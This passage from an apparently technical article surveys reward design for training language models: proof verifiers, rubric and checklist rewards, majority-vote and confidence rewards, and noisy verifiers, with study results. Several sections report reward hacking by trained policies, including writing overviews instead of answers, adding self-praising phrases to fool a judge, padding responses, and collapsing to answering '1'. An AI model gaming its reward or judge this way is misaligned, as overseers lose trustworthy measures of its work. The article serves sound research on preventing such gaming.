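The meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, but it rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs when it had to judge them itself. Comparing an analysis with an expert's is evidently much easier than finding the error.

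The researchers tested each stage on 94 proofs kept out of training. From the third row on, each row adds a change to the row above it.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the analysis as well | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More proofs labelled by experts | 56.8% | 79.8% |
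| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the analysis improved the result by only a few of the 94 proofs. The larger changes came from the training data, which affected how strict the verifier was. Most of the expert-labelled proofs contained errors, so the verifier learned to reject too many proofs until the researchers added about 1,200 repaired ones.

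Requiring all eight passes to accept a proof still let through 15% of invalid proofs, along with 79.4% of valid ones. If the passes had made mistakes independently, the requirement would have let through almost no invalid proofs and only 19% of valid ones. The passes therefore mostly gave the same verdicts, including the wrong ones.

This training method needs an expert's analysis of each proof, which makes it expensive to extend to new areas of mathematics. Kong and colleagues used the finished verifier to grade a benchmark and did not train a policy against it, so we don't know how often a policy would learn to write the kinds of invalid proof that the verifier accepts.

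## How can work with no single right answer be rewarded?

There are many good ways to reply to a parent who writes "My baby has a fever", and no single reference answer covers them. Designers often use a rubric instead, a list of criteria written for that particular prompt. A model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts into a reward.

### From criteria to a reward

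Suppose the rubric for the fever question has four criteria, each weighted by importance. A negative weight marks something the response should avoid.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs medical care at once | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 3 | No | Yes |
| Advises offering plenty of feeds | 2 | Yes | Yes |
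| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −4 | No | Yes |

A common formula adds up the weights of the criteria that the response meets, divides by the total of the positive weights, and replaces any negative result with 0:

$$R=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is a criterion's weight, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Answer A gets (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, and answer B gets (3 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.1.

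Another formula gives credit for avoiding the aspirin and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Answer A then gets 11/14 ≈ 0.79, B gets 5/14 ≈ 0.36, and a blank response gets 4/14 ≈ 0.29. After GRPO's normalisation, both formulas produce the same advantages unless the first has replaced a negative result with 0.

Either way, one criterion can make up for another. Without the aspirin, answer B would get 0.5 under the first formula, the same as a response that gave only the urgent warning.

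### Rubrics, overall scores and reward models

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a rubric works better than asking a judge for an overall score from 1 to 10. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

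| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

In the three rubric runs, the judge read all the criteria and gave a single score. In the paper's main comparison, this worked better overall than a weighted sum, so much of a rubric's benefit may come from telling the judge what to look for.

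HealthBench grades with rubrics, which favours policies trained on them. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing. Training with rubrics beat training with a plain overall score by up to 31% on HealthBench, but by only 7% on GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice science questions can be graded without a rubric.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares checklists with reward models trained on preferences. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 user instructions and used it to score pairs of responses. A smaller Qwen model then learned to favour the higher-scoring response in each pair. The table compares this method with choosing between responses using Skywork, a leading reward model, or an overall score from the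 same 72-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before training | Checklist | Skywork | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.3 |
| InFoBench, requirements met | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 |
| Arena-Hard, general requests | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval, general requests, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 33.4 |

Training with the checklist improved every result, but training on Skywork's scores gave better results on general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. A checklist seems most useful when a request contains specific requirements that a general measure of quality can overlook. Skywork was also better at predicting which of two responses people preferred (89.9% against 80.7% on difficult chat examples), yet training on its scores lowered the policy's FollowBench result.

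Policies also exploited the checklists. In early experiments, some wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly, without off-topic material.

### Judge errors and rubric errors

A judge error occurs when the judge misapplies a criterion, for example by accepting "see a doctor if you're worried" as the urgent warning about young babies. A rubric error occurs when the criteria leave out something important. The fever rubric doesn't mention length, so a response that puts the warning on its third page still gets full credit for it.

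*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, measured these errors separately. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

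A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses but took no part in training. On the untrained model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

Every 25 training iterations, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted one of these marks as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

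| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of wrong credits can rise simply because the policy has run out of real improvements. But scores on HealthBench, which the researchers graded with a different model, suggest that the policy also got worse. When trained with the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that level. The weak judge's share of wrong medical credits rose by about as much for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

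The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made similar kinds of mistake. In 36% of the 53,447 cases of wrong credit, the response met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the response didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. Some of these cases may be the panel's mistakes, since the strong judge matched human experts' verdicts about as well as the panel members did.

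Running a panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability of those responses fell when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without being shown it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, although the training reward kept rising.

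### Why a better judge isn't enough

The researchers looked for rubric errors by comparing the untrained model with the final medical policy from the strong judge's run. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The next table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

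| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely explanation is how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors and other faults carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

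A better judge applies the listed criteria more accurately, but it can't penalise faults the criteria don't cover. Even a perfect judge would therefore reward the policy for adding facts and disclaimers to an answer that was already too long. Ratings still fell less with a more accurate judge. In science, the overall rating fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

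The evidence that quality fell comes from model judges, whose instructions may have influenced the result. When they judged without the rubric, they had to count false claims and rate a long response with several errors below a short, accurate one. Each setting also had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the differences.

### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

A rubric can also fail because of how the designer combines its criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that a weighted sum encourages a policy to collect easy points instead of making difficult decisions. In the fever example, the advice about temperature and feeding earns as many points as the urgent warning, and a policy can give that advice without recognising an emergency.

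The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, then scored it on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt and on a separate set that physicians had agreed on and that was kept out of training. The physicians' criteria concern whether the response makes the right decision for the user, such as clearly stating an emergency referral.

| Reward | Criteria for each prompt | Physicians' agreed criteria |
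|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A response gets the points for an all-or-nothing group only if it meets every criterion in the group. For example, if the urgent warning and the temperature advice formed a group, a response would need both to get any of their 8 points. The rewritten groups also had conditions that cancelled the points, such as delaying urgent care.

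Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, while shortening the responses recovered almost none. The weighted sum is therefore part of the problem, but every trained model still scored well below the untrained one. A single score for the whole rubric worked as well as the rewritten groups, which is consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' results.

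Scores on comparable held-out criteria also fell in science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing. In science, one judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 1.2% of prompts, while another preferred it on 90.3%. Such judges can reveal a possible rubric error, but their preferences alone don't reliably measure quality.

### Who writes the rubric?

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes rubrics written by experts, by models, and by models with human help. Expert-written rubrics are expensive when every prompt needs its own. In the HealthBench experiment above, a model given a reference answer wrote rubrics that worked about as well as those written by people. When the model wrote rubrics without the reference answer, the policy trained on them scored 3.9 points lower.

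Models seem to be worse at writing negative criteria than positive ones. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the negative criteria from model-written rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models have trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Adding negative criteria may therefore do little for rubrics that mostly reward responses for including content, unless the criteria describe mistakes the policy actually makes.

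One way to find those faults is to look at real responses first. Viswanathan and colleagues gave the checklist-writing model several responses of varying quality and asked it to list the ways they could fail. Policies trained on these checklists met all the constraints on 75.3% of FollowBench tasks, compared with 72.8% for policies trained on checklists written from the instruction alone. The two methods did equally well on InFoBench. *RubricArmor* (2026) also tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

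### Revising the rubric during training

A rubric that works at first can become less useful as the policy learns to satisfy it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. With three criteria, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

For each criterion, a frozen copy of the original policy compares every pair of responses in the group. A response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so the average reward in a group is always one half. The policy can't raise that average by making every response longer or more elaborate, but this also means the training reward doesn't measure whether the responses are improving overall.

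The researchers used the new method to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short fiction. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's in 73.9% of comparisons, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. Human readers preferred the new method's stories over the untrained model's 70.5% of the time, which is stronger evidence of improvement than GPT-5.2's preference. But the new method changes both the rubric schedule and how the judge scores responses, so the gap between the two trained models doesn't show which change helped more.

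Another approach, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), randomly leaves out some of the rubric's criteria at each step, so the policy can't rely on the same list every time. It doesn't add criteria the original rubric lacked.

### Adding programmed checks

A program can check some criteria in a rubric exactly, even when it can't check the whole task. For example, it can count the words in a story while a judge assesses the plot. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged a program's verdict with the judge's score whenever they could write a suitable program. On FollowBench, the resulting policy scored 75.3%, compared with 73.8% without the programs and 73.6% without the judge.

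The programs can be wrong too. In one example, a response to a request for a Spanish translation contained gibberish in several languages. The program scored it 100 out of 100, while the judge scored it 0. Averaging the two scores reduced the program's error but still gave the response 50.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, mixes two kinds of reward to train a model that simulates computer environments. Given a command, the model has to predict what the terminal would show. A judge scores the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. On some tasks, a program also marks the prediction right or wrong. The developers combine the judge's scores and the program's verdicts in a ratio of 9 to 1.

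During training, the policy learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. The rule contributes a small part of the reward that these phrases can't raise, because it checks the actual result.

The rule has too little weight to cancel the incentive for self-praise by itself. The judge's score and the rule's score both go up to 25, but they are weighted 0.9 and 0.1, so passing the rule adds 2.5 points. If self-praise raises the judge's average rating from 3 to 4 out of 5, it adds 4.5 points. The developers therefore also hid the model's reasoning from the judge and told the judge to require exact matches for content that has only one correct form.

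### Checking each criterion separately

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from the Chinese company Huawei, uses programs more extensively. It trains models on questions about images and chooses how to check each criterion. If a criterion concerns a number, time, box or other checkable value, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the stored target. A judge checks the remaining criteria using a written reference.

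The model that extracts values doesn't get the target, because it might copy the target instead of reading the response. Neither the extractor nor the judge gets the image, because either one might solve the question itself and credit an answer that the response never gave.

The method also prevents minor criteria from making up for a serious failure. Some criteria are marked essential, and the reward is 0 if the response fails one of them or only partly meets two. If the urgent warning in the fever example were essential, a response without it would get nothing for its advice about temperature and feeding.

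The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three datasets and compared the method with ordinary RLVR, which checked only the final answer. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5% across 15 benchmarks.

| Training data | Ordinary RLVR | Robust rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| OpenMMR | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepVision | 77.4% | 78.2% |

The gain over ordinary RLVR was a modest 0.8 to 1.7 points. For both methods, the researchers reported results from the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so all the trained models' scores are probably somewhat too high.

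They also tested the verifier on ordinary responses and on responses designed to expose its weaknesses. Some of the latter worked through the problem without giving a final answer, and others came from deliberate attempts to fool the verifier. The last two columns show how often the verifier wrongly gave credit.

| Verifier | Accuracy on ordinary responses | False positives, no final answer | False positives, deliberate attacks |
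|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Targets visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No programmed check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

Removing the programmed check slightly improved accuracy on ordinary responses, so a designer who tested only those might have left it out. The check reduced false positives on both kinds of difficult response, but the full method still gave credit in 18% of the deliberate attacks. The extractor is a language model, and if it gives the program a value that the response doesn't contain, the program can accept a wrong response even when it compares values correctly.

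## Can a model's own confidence or majority vote serve as the reward?

Rules, tests, judges and rubrics assess a response from outside the policy. A reward can also come from the policy itself, based on the probability it gives to a stored answer, whether a response matches the answer most of its responses agree on, or its confidence in its own words. Using the probability of a stored answer removes the need for a checker but still requires a reference answer for every question. Voting and confidence need only the questions, so in principle they could train a model on problems that nobody has solved.

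### The probability of the reference answer

Suppose the policy has finished its reasoning about the sum of the primes below 20. Instead of letting it answer, the trainer inserts the stored answer, 77, and reads off the probability that the policy would have written it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call this method VeriFree and use that probability as the reward:

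$$R=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the policy's reasoning and $y^*$ is the reference answer. If the policy gives $y^*$ a probability of 0.6 after $x$ and $z$, an exact-match checker would return a reward of 1 for 60% of sampled answers and 0 for the rest, so both rewards average 0.6. VeriFree only removes the randomness of sampling a single answer.

The two are equal only if there is one correct way to write the answer. If the key is 1/2 and the policy has a 90% chance of writing 0.5, the reward is at most 0.1. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens, which limits the problem. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way rose from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.9% when a trained judge supplied the reward. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods were level.

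Longer answers cause another difficulty, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and one unexpected synonym can make it tiny. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the mean instead. They also subtract the score $r'$ that the reference gets when the policy answers without reasoning:

$$r=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i} p_i,\qquad \hat r=\min(1,\ \max(0,\ r-r'))$$

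If the probabilities of three tokens change from 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, their product rises fivefold, while their mean rises only from 0.537 to 0.550. With GRPO, subtracting $r'$ alone would have no effect, because $r'$ is the same for every response to a question. But the cut-off at 0 does have an effect, because it gives the same reward to all reasoning that made the reference less likely.

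The mean can also hide a decisive error. Suppose the reference is "is not safe" and the policy has concluded the opposite. It might give "is" a probability of 0.95, "not" 0.02, and "safe" 0.95 given the preceding "not". The mean is 0.64, but the product is 0.018.

The signal seems good in practice. Gupta and Joshi report an AUC of about 0.90 on general questions, meaning a correct response outranks a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based verifier and 0.69 for a judging model. The differences were smaller after training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks with RLPR and 52.6% with a rule-based verifier.

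### Letting the responses vote

Without a reference, the policy can produce its own answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), had the policy write 64 responses to each question and took the most common answer, $\hat a$, as the label. A response with answer $a_i$ then gets

$$R_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i=\hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

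The method still needs a program that can extract answers and recognise when two agree, so it suits numbers better than essays.

Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Some of that gain may not come from voting, because even random rewards can raise this model's math scores. But Llama-3.1-8B also improved, from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on a set of 500 MATH problems. On GPQA's science questions, however, the Qwen model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

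### Mostly wrong labels, mostly right rewards

When training on AIME began, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong response that doesn't match a wrong label still correctly gets no reward. Suppose all 10 responses to a question are wrong, and 3 give the same answer while the other 7 each give a different one. The shared answer becomes the label, so those 3 responses are wrongly rewarded. The other 7 correctly get nothing, so 70% of the rewards are correct.

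The reported figures fit this explanation. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's answers. If that share were the same for every question, the 63% of questions with wrong labels would wrongly reward about 10% of all responses (0.63 × 16.6%). The vote would also wrongly reject any correct responses to those questions, but wrong answers were probably even more scattered on the hardest ones, so fewer would be rewarded.

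An accuracy of 92% still overstates the quality of the training signal, because most of the correct rewards are zeros for wrong responses. In the group of 10, GRPO gives the three matching responses an advantage of +1.53 and the other seven −0.65, so all the positive reinforcement goes to a wrong answer. If one of the seven were correct, it would also get −0.65, whereas training on the true label would give it +3.

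The protection also disappears as the responses converge. If 9 of the 10 agreed on the wrong answer, only 10% of the rewards would be right.

### The policy sharpens what it already believes

Training on the vote makes the responses converge. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, start from the policy that would maximise the vote reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If the majority answer now has probability $p$, that policy gives it

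$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% in four rounds. Real updates move only part of the way each time, but if the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is correct.

Confidence rewards have a similar effect. One of them, self-certainty, measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities are from treating every token as equally likely. Others reward low entropy (little uncertainty about the next token) or a high probability for the whole response. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. Training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was right on 22 of them. The answer went from wrong to right on two and from right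 to wrong on one.

The policy can also exploit the way confidence is calculated. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the response gets longer. At 0.9 per token, it is 0.73 for three tokens and 0.04 for thirty. Rewarding this probability taught the policy to write very short responses. Entropy rewards, which average over the tokens, taught it to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting avoided both failures and deteriorated more slowly.

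### Gains that turn into collapse

He and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority vote as the reward. At first it did as well as a model trained on true answers. Then, according to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the proxy reward kept rising. Different settings changed when the collapse came but rarely prevented it. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

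*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a similar run in which the policy learned to answer "1" to almost every question. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose true answer was 1.

Training on some problems must change the model's answers to others, because the model came to answer "1" even on problems where that was not initially the majority answer. If training had only made the model more certain of each problem's initial majority answer, accuracy would have settled near the share of problems whose initial majority was right.

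The same spillover between problems can help. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, calculated that when an ordinary batch update changes a model's responses to a problem, less than 1% of the change comes from that problem itself. In the first batch for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. The update from the votes still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, because the other problems in the batch pushed the policy in a useful direction. The errors mostly cancelled because the wrong majorities pushed in different directions.

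Confidence rewards are at a disadvantage to majority voting because they favour the same kind of response on every problem, so their errors add up. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the expected update and the update from true answers was 0.997 for majority voting and 0.902 for self-certainty, a confidence reward (1 means the same direction).

Wilson and colleagues followed the training for only 20 steps, too few to rule out a later collapse. Over the nine steps they compared, the voting errors already accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. By the end, rewards based on true answers had also improved accuracy on 500 MATH problems more than voting had. The accuracy of single responses rose by 26.2 points with true answers and 23.7 with voting. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 responses rose by 9.9 points with true answers and only 2.6 with voting.

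The number of training problems also matters. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When they chose 32 problems on which almost every majority answer was wrong, the policy still improved on other benchmarks. Their explanation is that a small set changes the policy only locally. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to a direction of change that the problems share. Removing that direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is stronger evidence of the cause than the correlation with size. Models that were confident at the start never collapsed in its experiments.

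Across seven models, He and colleagues found that the models that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from training on true answers. A developer may therefore be able to use a short run without labels to choose which model to train.

Average accuracy can hide damage even without a collapse. If two of ten responses are correct and most of the others agree on the same wrong answer, rewarding the majority answer trains the policy to stop giving the correct one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which 21.6% of problems were lost this way and only 0.7% were newly learned, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

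### A little outside checking

Checking the majority answer can stop the policy from reinforcing its own mistakes, and it takes only one check per question. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) translates the question and the majority answer into Lean and tries to prove the result. If the proof succeeds, responses with that answer get the reward. If it fails, the method slightly penalises the majority answer and favours the more common of the remaining answers. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and general tasks.

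| Reward | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Lean check; if it fails, no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Lean check; if it fails, favour other answers | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Lean check; if it fails, reward the majority | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

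On all three models, the full method, which is the Lean system mentioned earlier, worked nearly as well as using true answers as the reward. About one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong, compared with about one in four for a judging model. The Lean check also missed 12% of the correct majority answers, and the method then penalised them.

As Chen and colleagues define the rewards, the version in the last row of the table rewards the majority answer whether the check succeeds or fails, which is exactly what plain voting does. The two should score the same, yet they differ by more than 4 points on one model and more than 7 on another. Either the implementations differed or chance has a large effect, so the row does not support Chen and colleagues' claim that it proves rewarding an unconfirmed majority is dangerous. Chance could also explain the full method's advantage over voting,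 which is less than 3 points on every model.

Using true labels for some of the problems also helps. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that training became stable when they left out the problems whose majority label was wrong, which confirmed that these labels were the main cause of collapse. They then allowed true labels for 20% of the problems. Training still collapsed when they chose the 20% at random, but not when they chose the problems where the true label would change the advantages most.

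A true label is especially valuable when the correct response was outvoted, because majority voting then penalises the response that the label would reinforce. The trainer can't calculate a label's effect before obtaining it, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict which majorities were wrong and how much correcting them would matter. Their method keeps the majority labels that look reliable, obtains true answers for the other problems where they seem most useful, and drops the rest. It performed better than plain majority voting and came much closer to the results of training on true answers. Some of the benefit probably comes from dropping doubtful problems, which requires no true labels.

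Even an inaccurate check can improve a majority vote if it doesn't decide the result alone. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives extra weight to answers that a software tool confirms. If a confirmed vote counted three times, two confirmed responses would outvote four unconfirmed ones that agreed on another answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25–39% of the answers the tool confirmed were correct, yet the weighted vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same tool to discard unconfirmed answers made the results worse.

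## How much random error can training tolerate?

Most of the answers the software tool confirmed were wrong, yet weighting the vote by its verdicts improved training. A verifier can be useful despite many mistakes if it accepts a larger share of correct responses than of wrong ones. When the policy can't learn to trigger the mistakes, a short calculation gives the amount of training signal that remains.

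### The signal that remains

Suppose the verifier accepts a share $a$ of wrong responses and rejects a share $b$ of correct ones. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, a correct response earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The gap between them is

$$J=(1-b)-a=1-a-b$$

Statisticians call this number Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses at the same rate.

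If $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, correct responses earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so the gap $J$ is 0.7. Training still favours correct responses, but the gap is 70% of what a perfect verifier would give. If $a=0.6$ and $b=0.5$, correct responses earn 0.5 on average and wrong ones earn 0.6, so $J=-0.1$ and training makes wrong responses more probable. If a verifier reverses each verdict with the same probability $p$, then $J=1-2p$, which is 0.4 when $p=0.3$ and 0 when $p=0.5$.

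The calculation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. This is false if, for example, the verifier accepts any response that contains a certain phrase. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that $J$ doesn't reliably predict the outcome of training when errors follow such a pattern. The policy must also sometimes solve the problem, because training can't reinforce a correct response that the policy never writes.

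GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a large group, the average advantage of correct responses therefore exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$ instead of $J$, where $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and $q$ is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. Since $\sigma$ is positive, the sign of $J$ still determines whether the policy gets better or worse.

### Testing the prediction

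Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived this result and tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained the model with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems and reversed the test suite's verdicts at chosen rates, independently for each response. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems. The table shows average accuracy over five runs of 1,410 steps.

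| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever $J$ was positive, barely changed when $J$ was 0 and almost stopped solving problems when $J$ was negative. That last drop is surprisingly large for a $J$ so close to 0. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer responses that ran into the length limit. Such responses earned no reward even if their reasoning was sound, which would have lowered $J$ further.

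Zhang's experiment with leaky test suites also fits the theory. Those suites still had a positive $J$, and the share of false positives shrank in one of the three models, as the theory predicts, but stayed flat in the other two.

The theory also predicts that every run with a positive $J$ will eventually reach the same accuracy, though noisy runs will take longer. The experiment stopped too early to test this. Rad and colleagues estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed, but their formulas imply a greater delay late in training. Reducing the remaining share of wrong responses tenfold multiplies the number of steps by about 3 with a perfect verifier, but by about 10 if the verifier produces any false negatives. A fixed training budget may therefore run out before the noisy run catches up.

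### When false positives cost more

Of the two runs with $J=0.3$, the one with false positives ended 1.4 points worse. The standard deviation may explain this difference. The table shows the gap $J/\sigma$ for the same two verifiers at three levels of ability.

| Share of responses that are correct | 70% false positives, no false negatives | 70% false negatives, no false positives |
|---|---|---|
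| 10% | 0.68 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 0.68 |

When only 10% of responses are correct, the verifier with false positives accepts 73% of all responses, most of them wrong, so a correct response gets only a small advantage. The verifier with false negatives accepts only 3%, but all of them are correct, so each accepted response gets a large advantage.

These figures are for very large groups. In a group of eight, the verifier with false negatives often rejects every response, which leaves no signal. When 10% of responses are correct, the gaps for groups of eight are 0.60 with false positives and 0.76 with false negatives. The difference is in the same direction as for very large groups, but much smaller.

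When the policy is correct 90% of the time, the order reverses and false negatives do more harm than false positives. Rad and colleagues' advice that false positives are especially dangerous therefore suits a policy that usually fails, like theirs. They cite their formulas for late training as support, but those formulas support the opposite conclusion, because false negatives are what slow learning near the end.

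### Heavy noise with small losses

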